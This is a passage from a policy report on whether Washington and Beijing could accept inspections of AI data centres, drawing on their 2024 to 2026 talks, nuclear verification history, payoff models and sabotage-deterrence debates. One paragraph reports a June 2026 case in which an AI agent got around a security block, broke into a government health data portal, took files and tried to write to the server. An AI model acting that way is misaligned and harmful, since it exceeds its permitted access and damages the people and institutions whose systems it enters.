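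The loop isn't inevitable. At Votkinsk, Soviet fears about the American X-ray machine caused a tense month, but both countries then accepted a set of procedures, and neither kept demanding more access. However, the machine did much the same job for years, and the length of a missile stage didn't become more revealing over time. AI monitoring would need more frequent changes, and each one would give both governments a chance to reopen the argument.

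Daley therefore recommends joint testing before the two sides settle into fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, which is far too long for AI, so Daley suggests short cycles of tests that might begin unofficially. The tests should also measure how quickly inspectors detect a forbidden run, because a warning comes too late to be useful if someone has already copied the model.

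### Which objections remain

The designs deal best with the commercial objection. If the gateway and the joint data centre work as intended, no foreign official needs to see a company's weights, code or customer data. This would remove much of what made drug companies oppose biological inspections. The remaining risk is mostly in the joint data centre, which would receive the most valuable models from both countries and be an obvious target for spies. Companies may reasonably refuse to send anything there until it has withstood years of attempted break-ins. The draft superintelligence treaty offers companies much less protection, since its inspectors would read the code.

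The designs are less helpful for protecting military secrets. A gateway could hash classified messages without revealing them, but checking a hash would mean sending the classified data to a building that the rival had helped to inspect. A government might allow this for routine work but never for intelligence on the rival itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which considers rules for a possible deal between the United States and China, notes that monitoring has to withstand more determined cheating if armed forces are not exempt. Military sites therefore need the most reliable equipment, but hosts will allow the least access there. Encryption also cannot hide the size of a military cluster from people who have to check its cables.

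The sovereignty objection remains almost entirely unanswered. Foreign equipment would be attached to every outside cable, and foreign inspectors would still have to examine the building. Hosts would have some control because they could see everything that left the site, much as Chinese officials could see which audit papers the Americans had read. That may be enough for a limited agreement to declare large training runs, but the draft treaty requires far more. To leave it, a country would first have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its larger chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

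## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed since 2024

Since May 2024 the United States and China have held official talks on AI, agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and promised to warn each other about AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI or to let anyone inspect it.

### Geneva and Lima

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in November 2023, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the delegations had mismatched expertise. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

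The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risks, while China seemed to treat them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. That would give China little reason to raise a subject as awkward as inspection.

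In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, calls the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement is a declaration of intent, so inspectors cannot check it, and the same is true of China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

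The Geneva channel ended with the change of American government in January 2025, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks until the autumn of 2026. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the Geneva discussions as modest.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks took about four months to begin. In July Paul Triolo, an analyst at a consulting firm, said a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but no major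 problems, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Bessent led the American side. Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The two sides nevertheless discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

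At the Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that, as he understood it, the incident channel was already operating.

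An OpenAI executive had compared the idea to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The Americans and Soviets signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, while they were still deadlocked over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. The hotline opened that August, the same month they signed a test ban without inspections. Each government could use the line without revealing anything it wanted to keep secret.

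The AI channel may be harder to use well because the American announcement doesn't define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. One event that might qualify occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data ran into a security block. According to CCTV, the agent found a way around it, broke into a government health institute's data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server.

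If the server had been in Shanghai, Washington could have used the channel to explain that the break-in was an accident. Beijing would have had only Washington's word for it, unless OpenAI also handed over its logs. A serious incident might therefore lead one government to ask, for the first time, to see the records of a company in the other country. That would be a very limited inspection, but both governments might accept it more readily than a permanent system, because the country that caused the accident would want to be believed.

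On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.

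It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The presidents discussed AI, but Bessent describes no separate session of the dialogue in the Reuters report on the interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met quietly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

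### One agreement in two versions

Washington and Beijing published separate, slightly different accounts of what they had agreed in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table also includes the accounts from May and November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May 2026** | Talks on AI "protocols", to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments, with no details of its subject |
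| **Washington, September 2026** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", already established; next exchange "by November"; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", which the two sides agree to establish; next exchange "in November"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans must be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Xi called on both countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control |

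The most visible difference is the name for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence". Stan reports that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text kept the old one. When reporters asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Each government could therefore use its own term at home.

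That flexibility does no harm in a promise to talk, but an inspection treaty would need a single definition. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban superintelligence, but Trump uses the term to cover chatbots too. Inspectors can't check whether a data centre complies with a rule if the two governments disagree about which AI systems the rule covers.

The November understanding has a more serious ambiguity. In one sentence Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision AI makes, but he also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If an officer ordered an attack and then let drones choose their own targets for a week, that would satisfy the narrower version, because a human launched the operation, but probably not the broader one. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has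 explained how the arrangement will work.

The understanding still goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. It is also a small step forward from February, when both governments declined to endorse voluntary principles on military AI at the A Coruña summit.

The passages on AI that the two governments published in September do not mention verification or inspection, and neither does Bessent's description of the November understanding. Checking compliance with that understanding would be extremely difficult, partly because inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret systems either country owns. They could confirm that a command system has a button for human approval, but not that the officer who presses it has time to read the AI's recommendation.

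The promises that American and Chinese leaders made in Lima and Shenzhen concern conduct that neither side can observe from outside, unlike the nuclear tests banned in 1963. These promises may influence how officers are trained and what they buy, but they don't show that either government is ready to be checked.

### What American officials want

The United States officially favours talks but not binding international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan also quotes him as rejecting "a globalist scheme of control", a description that would presumably cover an inspectorate with the power to enter American data centres.

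Trump has been less consistent. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes his target more narrowly, as global rules that could constrain AI.

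Trump's condition about China could in principle favour inspections. A limit that both countries observe wouldn't leave the United States behind, and inspectors could help show that China was complying. But Trump has not made this argument publicly, and American officials have mostly tried to preserve the country's lead in other ways. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Senate leaders are adding chip controls to the annual defence bill with the same aim.

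Treasury Secretary Bessent presents the understanding on military AI as separate from competition, but also argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a government that expects to stay ahead sees little gain from mutual restraint, so it will tolerate very little inspection.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants much more oversight than the government does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposes that American law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026),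 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

Amodei speaks for a company, not the government, and the evaluators in the plan would operate under American law. But if American laboratories had to stop for a 90-day waiting period, they would soon want to know whether Chinese laboratories were using the time to catch up. A domestic rule could therefore lead Americans to demand inspections in China, and China would probably ask for the same access in return.

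### What Beijing and its scholars want

China's official statements are warmer about cooperation but just as vague about inspections. In July the foreign ministry said China was willing to carry out the two presidents' understanding on AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). In September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". China would let its own engineers do such safety checks, but it is unclear from Xie's remark whether it would let American engineers do them.

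In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

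Although this draft is about trade, it could affect inspections. Some verification schemes would have a developer send its model to a jointly run data centre. If that centre were outside China, a Chinese company might need an export licence to take part, so the Chinese government could block a check without formally refusing it. Negotiators could prevent this by writing an exception for treaty inspections.

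Chinese scholars are more specific than officials. Their views are not government policy, though they help to shape the debate in Beijing. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, would base cooperation with the United States on three principles, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises:

- Both countries should exchange the same things, including incident reports and methods for testing models. China would not accept being drawn into compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".
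- Cooperation should stick to high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. AI security should not become an excuse for treating civilian AI and cloud services as security matters.
- Global governance of AI must include developing countries and not become a closed club of a few powers.

In the phrase about American frameworks, Cai objects to who writes the rules, not to inspection itself. This is a strong objection to the Chip Security Act, which Congress wrote without China, but it wouldn't apply to a treaty that both countries had negotiated and under which both admitted inspectors.

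The other two principles could cause more difficulty for inspectors. Any serious count of AI chips would take inspectors into civilian cloud data centres, which Cai wants to protect from unnecessary security controls. Cai would presumably also dislike the council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because its only members at first would be the United States and China. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, comes closer to supporting a central role for the two countries, arguing that only they have the capacity to lead the world toward an effective framework.

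Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's security centre, calls a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic. Xiao prefers narrow projects, such as agreeing on terms, comparing how they test models, rehearsing responses to AI accidents, and reporting incidents. Xiao also warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) again argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

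Much of Xiao's May list resembles what the governments have since taken up. They agreed on an incident channel in September, and by November Bessent expected them to compare testing methods. This overlap suggests that Chinese scholars' proposals are a reasonable guide to what Beijing will discuss, though it doesn't show that Xiao influenced the governments, since these are obvious places to start. Nothing on Xiao's list would bring a foreign official into a Chinese data centre.

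Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, wants to build on the Lima statement. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on "red lines", with more detailed ways to assess and control the risks. Red lines would give inspectors something to check, but checking these would require access to some of the most secret computers in both countries.

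### Inspectors that companies already accept

American AI companies already accept some outside review at home. In September 2026 they reached an agreement with the White House on internal and external review. An Illinois law signed in July will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027.

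Some companies have also let a foreign government test their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 with its cyber safeguards switched off. Foreign testing is better evidence than a domestic audit that the United States might accept inspections, but this case is limited because Britain is a close American ally and Anthropic cooperated voluntarily.

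These arrangements show that developers can let outsiders examine powerful models and stay in business. Staff learn to prepare records for a reviewer and to protect the files the reviewer doesn't need. If auditors work for years without leaking anything, the commercial objection to inspection should weaken. Trial inspections helped the chemical industry accept treaty inspectors in much the same way.

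However, a domestic reviewer avoids most of the reasons for refusing a foreign one:

- **Sovereignty:** An auditor working under Illinois law exercises American authority. A Chinese inspector in the same building would exercise authority that Washington had given up.
- **Military secrecy:** The US government already knows what work it has placed in a commercial data centre. It can give a domestic reviewer a security clearance, or send the reviewer elsewhere.
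- **Commercial secrecy:** A company can sue an American auditor who steals its model weights. If a Chinese inspector took them home, it would have little chance of getting them back or of stopping a Chinese competitor from using them.

Domestic reviewers mostly want to know whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer follows its own safety rules. They can often find this out by questioning the model and reading documents. A treaty inspector would instead want to rule out a forbidden training run, which requires chip counts and usage logs. A laboratory might pass its annual audit without producing those records.

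Domestic inspection of American nuclear plants is a very poor guide to how often foreign inspectors will come. Every civilian nuclear power station in the United States has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but over 40 years the IAEA inspected fewer than one in twenty of the eligible American facilities, mainly because of cost.

The decision to accept inspections under a treaty also belongs to governments rather than AI companies. Anthropic can invite British testers without a treaty, but it couldn't give China a right to inspect a data centre that also does work for the Pentagon. A president could sign a treaty that every AI company opposed, although the companies' consent would make ratification easier.

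### What silence about inspections means

Inspections do not appear in the public record, but their absence is weak evidence that the two governments would refuse them. The governments have not agreed on a limit for inspectors to verify, and each can confirm that the other answered a call about an incident without visiting a data centre.

Earlier negotiators discussed inspections when they were trying to ban something, and even then they could take years to reach the subject. The United States made its "any time and place" inspection offer more than five years after the INF talks opened. Washington and Beijing have barely begun, having held their first AI talks under the current US administration in September 2026.

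The two governments' silence on intrusive AI inspections is only weak evidence that they would refuse them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an observer sees a 20% chance that both will accept inspections within ten years. Suppose also that there is a 95% chance they would say nothing this early if they are going to accept, and a 100% chance if they are going to refuse. The silence should then lower the observer's estimate only to about 19%.

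The same silence about inspections would be much stronger evidence of refusal if the two governments were already negotiating a cap on training runs. If the chance of silence at that stage were 30% for governments that would eventually accept inspections and 80% for governments that would refuse, the estimated chance of acceptance would fall from 20% to about 9%. The drop would be smaller if they were planning to rely on satellites alone.

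Kratsios rejected international control in principle, which is evidence against American acceptance, at least under the present government. Cai's conditions would allow inspections that both countries design, but Cai doesn't speak for Beijing. Researchers from both countries published a joint paper on verification five days after the Shenzhen summit, so experts can discuss the subject, though neither government has adopted it.

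Even without a treaty, the dialogue could produce better evidence of whether the two governments would accept inspections. Bessent wants them to compare how they test models before release. They could start by exchanging written descriptions, which would reveal very little, and then run the same test on a harmless model in both countries. If one government asked to watch the other's test in person, the response would be better evidence than anything either has said about AI since 2024.

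## What reciprocity, benefits or pressure could change

A government that refuses inspections today might accept them if it got the same rights in return, if the other side offered something it wanted, or if refusing became dangerous. Each of these has changed governments' minds before, though seldom on a matter as important to them as AI is to the United States and China.

### Equal rights and unequal costs

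If inspection rights were equal, no party could complain, as many members of the NPT do, that the strongest countries had unfairly exempted themselves. China has demanded equal treatment on AI. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, quotes a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that many observers read as setting conditions for the September talks. CCTV argued that if the United States wants to discuss rules, it must first prove that they work equally well against its own companies, including through outside audits.

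Bessent's objection to a pause is also about reciprocity. He said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Inspections that showed China had paused would remove that objection, though Bessent may have other reasons for wanting to continue.

But negotiators would have to decide what "equal" means. Suppose the United States has 70 large AI sites and China has 10, roughly the ratio of the computing power each has added since 2022. If each side gets 10 visits a year, American inspectors could see every Chinese site, while Chinese inspectors could see a seventh of the American ones. If each side may visit every site once, the United States would host seven times as many inspections. Both rules are equal in one sense, but either government could call them unfair.

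Even with the same number of visits on both sides, the leader might pay a higher price, because it has more secrets worth copying.

### When the leader refuses

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates when two rivals would voluntarily pause frontier AI. The payoffs are assumptions, not estimates, and are multiplied by ten here. Each country values its survival at 10. Control over a world shaped by AI is worth another 40, split equally between them. If both race, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of this value, and racing subtracts 8 from each country's payoff. If both pause, the chance is 10% and pausing subtracts 2.

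- Both pause: 0.9 × (10 + 20) − 2 = 25 for each country
- Both race: 0.6 × (10 + 20) − 8 = 10 for each country

Restraint is therefore worth 15 to each side. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the harm from leaked secrets. For simplicity, the version below leaves out that spending and assumes that leaks reduce the leader's payoff by 6 and the follower's by 3.

Gan also assumes that a race would leave control evenly divided, but a leader may expect to win more than half. If it expects 75%, its lead is worth 0.6 × 40 × 0.25 = 6, where 0.6 is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and 0.25 is the share beyond half. The follower expects to lose the same amount. For a lead of value *V*, the leader gains 15 − 6 − *V* from an inspected pause and the follower gains 15 − 3 + *V*.

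| Share of control the leader expects from a race | Value of the lead | Leader's gain from the treaty | Follower's gain from the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Almost 100% | 12 | −3 | 24 |

Both countries accept inspections as long as the leader expects less than 87.5% of the control. A leader that is almost certain of winning refuses, but the follower could persuade it with a side payment worth more than 3, and could offer up to 24.

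Halving the leader's loss from leaks would make it indifferent between accepting and refusing inspections, even without payment. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that governments could reduce leaks with fairly minor efforts, such as keeping the clusters that train advanced models separate from computers that run military AI. This separation would protect military work but not a developer's training methods.

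A leader that is confident of winning is also harder to deter from cheating. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the two countries expect to share control equally. If the leader is almost certain to win a race, that chance must rise to 70%, because getting caught only returns it to a race it expects to win. Inspectors would then need more access, which would probably leak more information, so a payment of 3 would be too small.

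In this example, China would sign and the United States would need persuading. Yet many of the benefits in current proposals would go mainly to China. Those benefits make more sense if China is the reluctant side, which it could be, because a closed state may lose more from leaks than an open one. With control evenly divided, China would refuse if its loss from leaks were above 15.

### Trading chips for access

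Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The threat of losing access to these chips would be strong because so few companies can supply them. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control.

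Beijing complains that American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are meant to hold back China's development, so it would presumably value some relief. But it has steered Chinese companies away from Nvidia's H20, which suggests that offering second-rate chips would win few concessions.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, opposes such a trade. He argues that a country can't make advanced AI safe as a half-hearted concession to a rival, and that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls. This is a good argument against offering concessions for promises about safety work, which depends on effort that outsiders can't easily judge. It is weaker against offering them for inspections, because inspectors can count chips whether or not the host is enthusiastic.

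The danger to American security is a more serious problem. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The United States would then have less time to respond to cheating, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. On Gan's assumptions, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. A large shipment of chips offered in exchange for inspections could therefore make those inspections inadequate.

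Washington could offer chips that are good at running finished models but poor at training new ones. Scher and Thiergart list such chips as an option, though making them poor enough at training may take more engineering work. The chips would also be less safe to sell if finished models can do much of the research that leads to better ones.

The United States also can't take chips back after delivery. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Computing power rented in a third country would meet those conditions better because the supplier could switch it off, but the United States restricted such rentals in November.

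### Markets, research and warning

International agencies often attract members by sharing technology. As Wasil and colleagues note, the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and an AI agency could share useful applications in the same way. That offer appeals most to countries that lack the technology. China already has capable models, and its companies let anyone download many of them for free, so neither government needs the other's models very much.

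Access to American models would also be controversial in Washington, which accuses Chinese laboratories of copying them through distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese companies as possible ways to reassure a rival, but warns that sharing technology can also strengthen it. Wider access to each other's markets would be less dangerous, but it would help companies more than security officials, who may have the stronger objections to inspection.

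Shared safety research carries less risk. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their latest work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on keeping those systems under control. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Some tests are harder to share, because knowing how to check for a dangerous ability can be close to knowing how to build it.

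Verified safety research by both countries could also make an agreement last longer. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a trailing country that cheated could catch up in 12 months at the start but in 5.7 months after two years. Eventually the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause. This happens after 18.9 months in the main example, or after 25.5 months if both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research.

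Safety research, however, is a weak bargaining tool. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might want to publish its research even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models would benefit everyone. China has no reason to admit inspectors in exchange for research it will get anyway.

Warnings about the other side's advances are a better inducement, because the inspections themselves would provide those warnings. Daley thinks both countries might accept limited monitoring for this purpose if they expect AI development to continue, doubt that a small lead would become permanent, and fear the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. A country in the lead that expects a lasting monopoly would refuse, because inspections would alert its rival and weaken its advantage.

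China may have its own reason to want inspections of American laboratories. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party probably fears a rogue model from an American company, rushed out under pressure from competitors and investors, more than one from a Chinese company, which the party can control. If so, Beijing would value inspections in California for the warning they could give, as well as in return for admitting Americans to Chinese data centres. Washington has less to gain from such warning while it believes it is comfortably ahead.

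### Economic pressure

Sanctions and rewards have sometimes persuaded a country to accept intrusive inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how UN sanctions and negotiations led Iran to accept extensive monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then began to reduce its compliance. China might reasonably ask how long the United States would keep a promise about chips.

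Iran was also far weaker than China. The closest example involving China is the threat to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, which helped to open their audit papers. A similar threat over chips would be less effective because the United States already withholds its best ones. It would first have to offer them, which would again risk strengthening China.

China has even less economic leverage over American participation, because American companies design most of the leading chips. Mutual exclusion also depends on countries staying united, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that negotiators could stop a member from later abandoning shared export controls. Pressure on a leader that expects to win would probably have to come from fear of what its rival might do.

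### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such fear will arise by itself. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their case, with the details that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later added, goes like this:

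1. A country that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. Rivals couldn't trust its promise not to do so, and would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. They would therefore prepare to sabotage the project. Data centres are large and hard to hide, security at most laboratories is lax, and chip supply chains are fragile.
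4. Knowing this, no country would openly try to build superintelligence alone.
5. Both sides would prefer reliable information to guesswork, so they would develop ways to verify what the other was doing, including data-centre inspections.

The fifth step matters most for inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could supply one. They expect this threat could push even reluctant states into mutually beneficial agreements.

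Critics doubt that anyone would know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in many small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the clearest line is fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without people. They add that vague threats can work too, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be for the United States to answer with nuclear weapons. Both points are reasonable, but AI already helps build new models, and outsiders would struggle to tell when it had started doing all the work.

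The threat may also be hard to believe. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks could start a war, and they might only delay a project, because companies can repair data centres and move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the attacker doesn't need to destroy everything or be identifiable, as long as it can disrupt the dangerous project.

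A country may race even if it believes the threat of an attack on its AI project. It would also lose the project by stopping, so it may see little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the country down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, and might lead it to use less alarming methods.

Even if the threat works at first, it could become more dangerous later. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving only missile strikes. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence would carry these risks, and that agreed warnings and gradual escalation would reduce them.

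One reason for inspections is that better information would reduce mistakes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that deterrence requires more reliable observation of rivals than its supporters admit. But an inspector who learns how a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. If both countries are openly planning sabotage, each visit helps the other side choose its targets. The threat of sabotage could therefore increase both the demand for inspections and their risks.

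Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their societies and infrastructure better able to survive AI-related harm. The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, with no single step that gives one country control over the other. If Mazarr is right, both governments would have less reason to sabotage each other's projects and less reason to accept very intrusive inspections. If progress is sudden, promises of restraint may not be enough.

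The case for MAIM is mostly theoretical. No country has openly used the threat of sabotage to get inspectors into a rival great power's AI laboratories. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is a discouraging comparison. Its leaders obstructed inspectors partly because they feared the inspectors were helping to plan an attack.

### Trying it before signing it

The joint tests that Daley recommends have a precedent in nuclear arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they couldn't agree on how to measure each other's explosions, and the treaty remained unratified. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an American explosion in Nevada. The Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. Two years after this Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries ratified the treaty with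 new inspection rules.

The trial probably helped because both sides had seen its measurements and no longer had to argue about what the instruments could do. The treaty already existed and its limit was clear, advantages that an AI trial would lack. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving quickly.

In an AI version, each country could train a harmless model on 1,000 H100 chips for about a month, performing 10^24 operations. The visitors would estimate the size of the run from power use, logs and network traffic, and compare their answer with the true figure. The host's experts could try to reconstruct secrets from the same data. If the visitors' estimate was badly wrong, or the experts learned too much, both governments would find out before risking a real model.

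The next step could be to inspect one or two commercial data centres in each country. Inspectors at so few sites couldn't rule out a forbidden training run elsewhere, but each side could end the trial if the leaks proved worse than expected. Mueller's advice to design agreements so that nobody gains much by abandoning them also favours small steps. But both governments might accept inspections at the easy sites and then treat the trial as a substitute for inspecting the important ones.

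### Who could block it at home

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can defeat one if all 100 vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed with seven votes to spare, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty won only 48 votes in 1999. Pressure from China could make ratification harder. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents might portray a deal made under the threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail, even if it served American interests.

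A president could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires by making a political agreement, as President Obama did with Iran. But President Trump abandoned that deal, and Congress would probably still have to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter private data centres.

American intelligence agencies can't formally veto a treaty, but senators would ask them whether they could detect cheating and what Chinese inspectors might learn. The agencies' answers could give opponents reasons to demand more certainty. But the agencies would also benefit from inspections in China, which would let them check estimates that now rely on satellites and spies. Their doubts don't always decide the vote, either. The Senate approved the INF Treaty even though the agencies disagreed over hidden Soviet missiles.

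China's legislature is unlikely to reject a treaty that the party leadership supports. The military could be a greater obstacle. It answers to a commission that Xi chairs, so it probably couldn't overrule him, but it could persuade him to reject the treaty or to classify the most important sites as military. Its generals debate such questions in secret, so American negotiators might learn of an objection very late.

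American AI companies are better placed than Chinese ones to resist inspections openly, but some now favour a form of verification. More than 1,300 employees signed the July letter on pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Anthropic has said it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. Admitting Chinese inspectors to a particular laboratory would be much harder than endorsing such a mechanism in general.

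Governments could also offer incentives to companies. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that companies join restrictive arrangements to win better-paid government work, avoid losing markets, or get help with the cost of compliance. But a bargain over chips would divide the industry. Nvidia would regain Chinese customers, while American AI developers would face stronger Chinese competitors and have to open their laboratories to inspectors.
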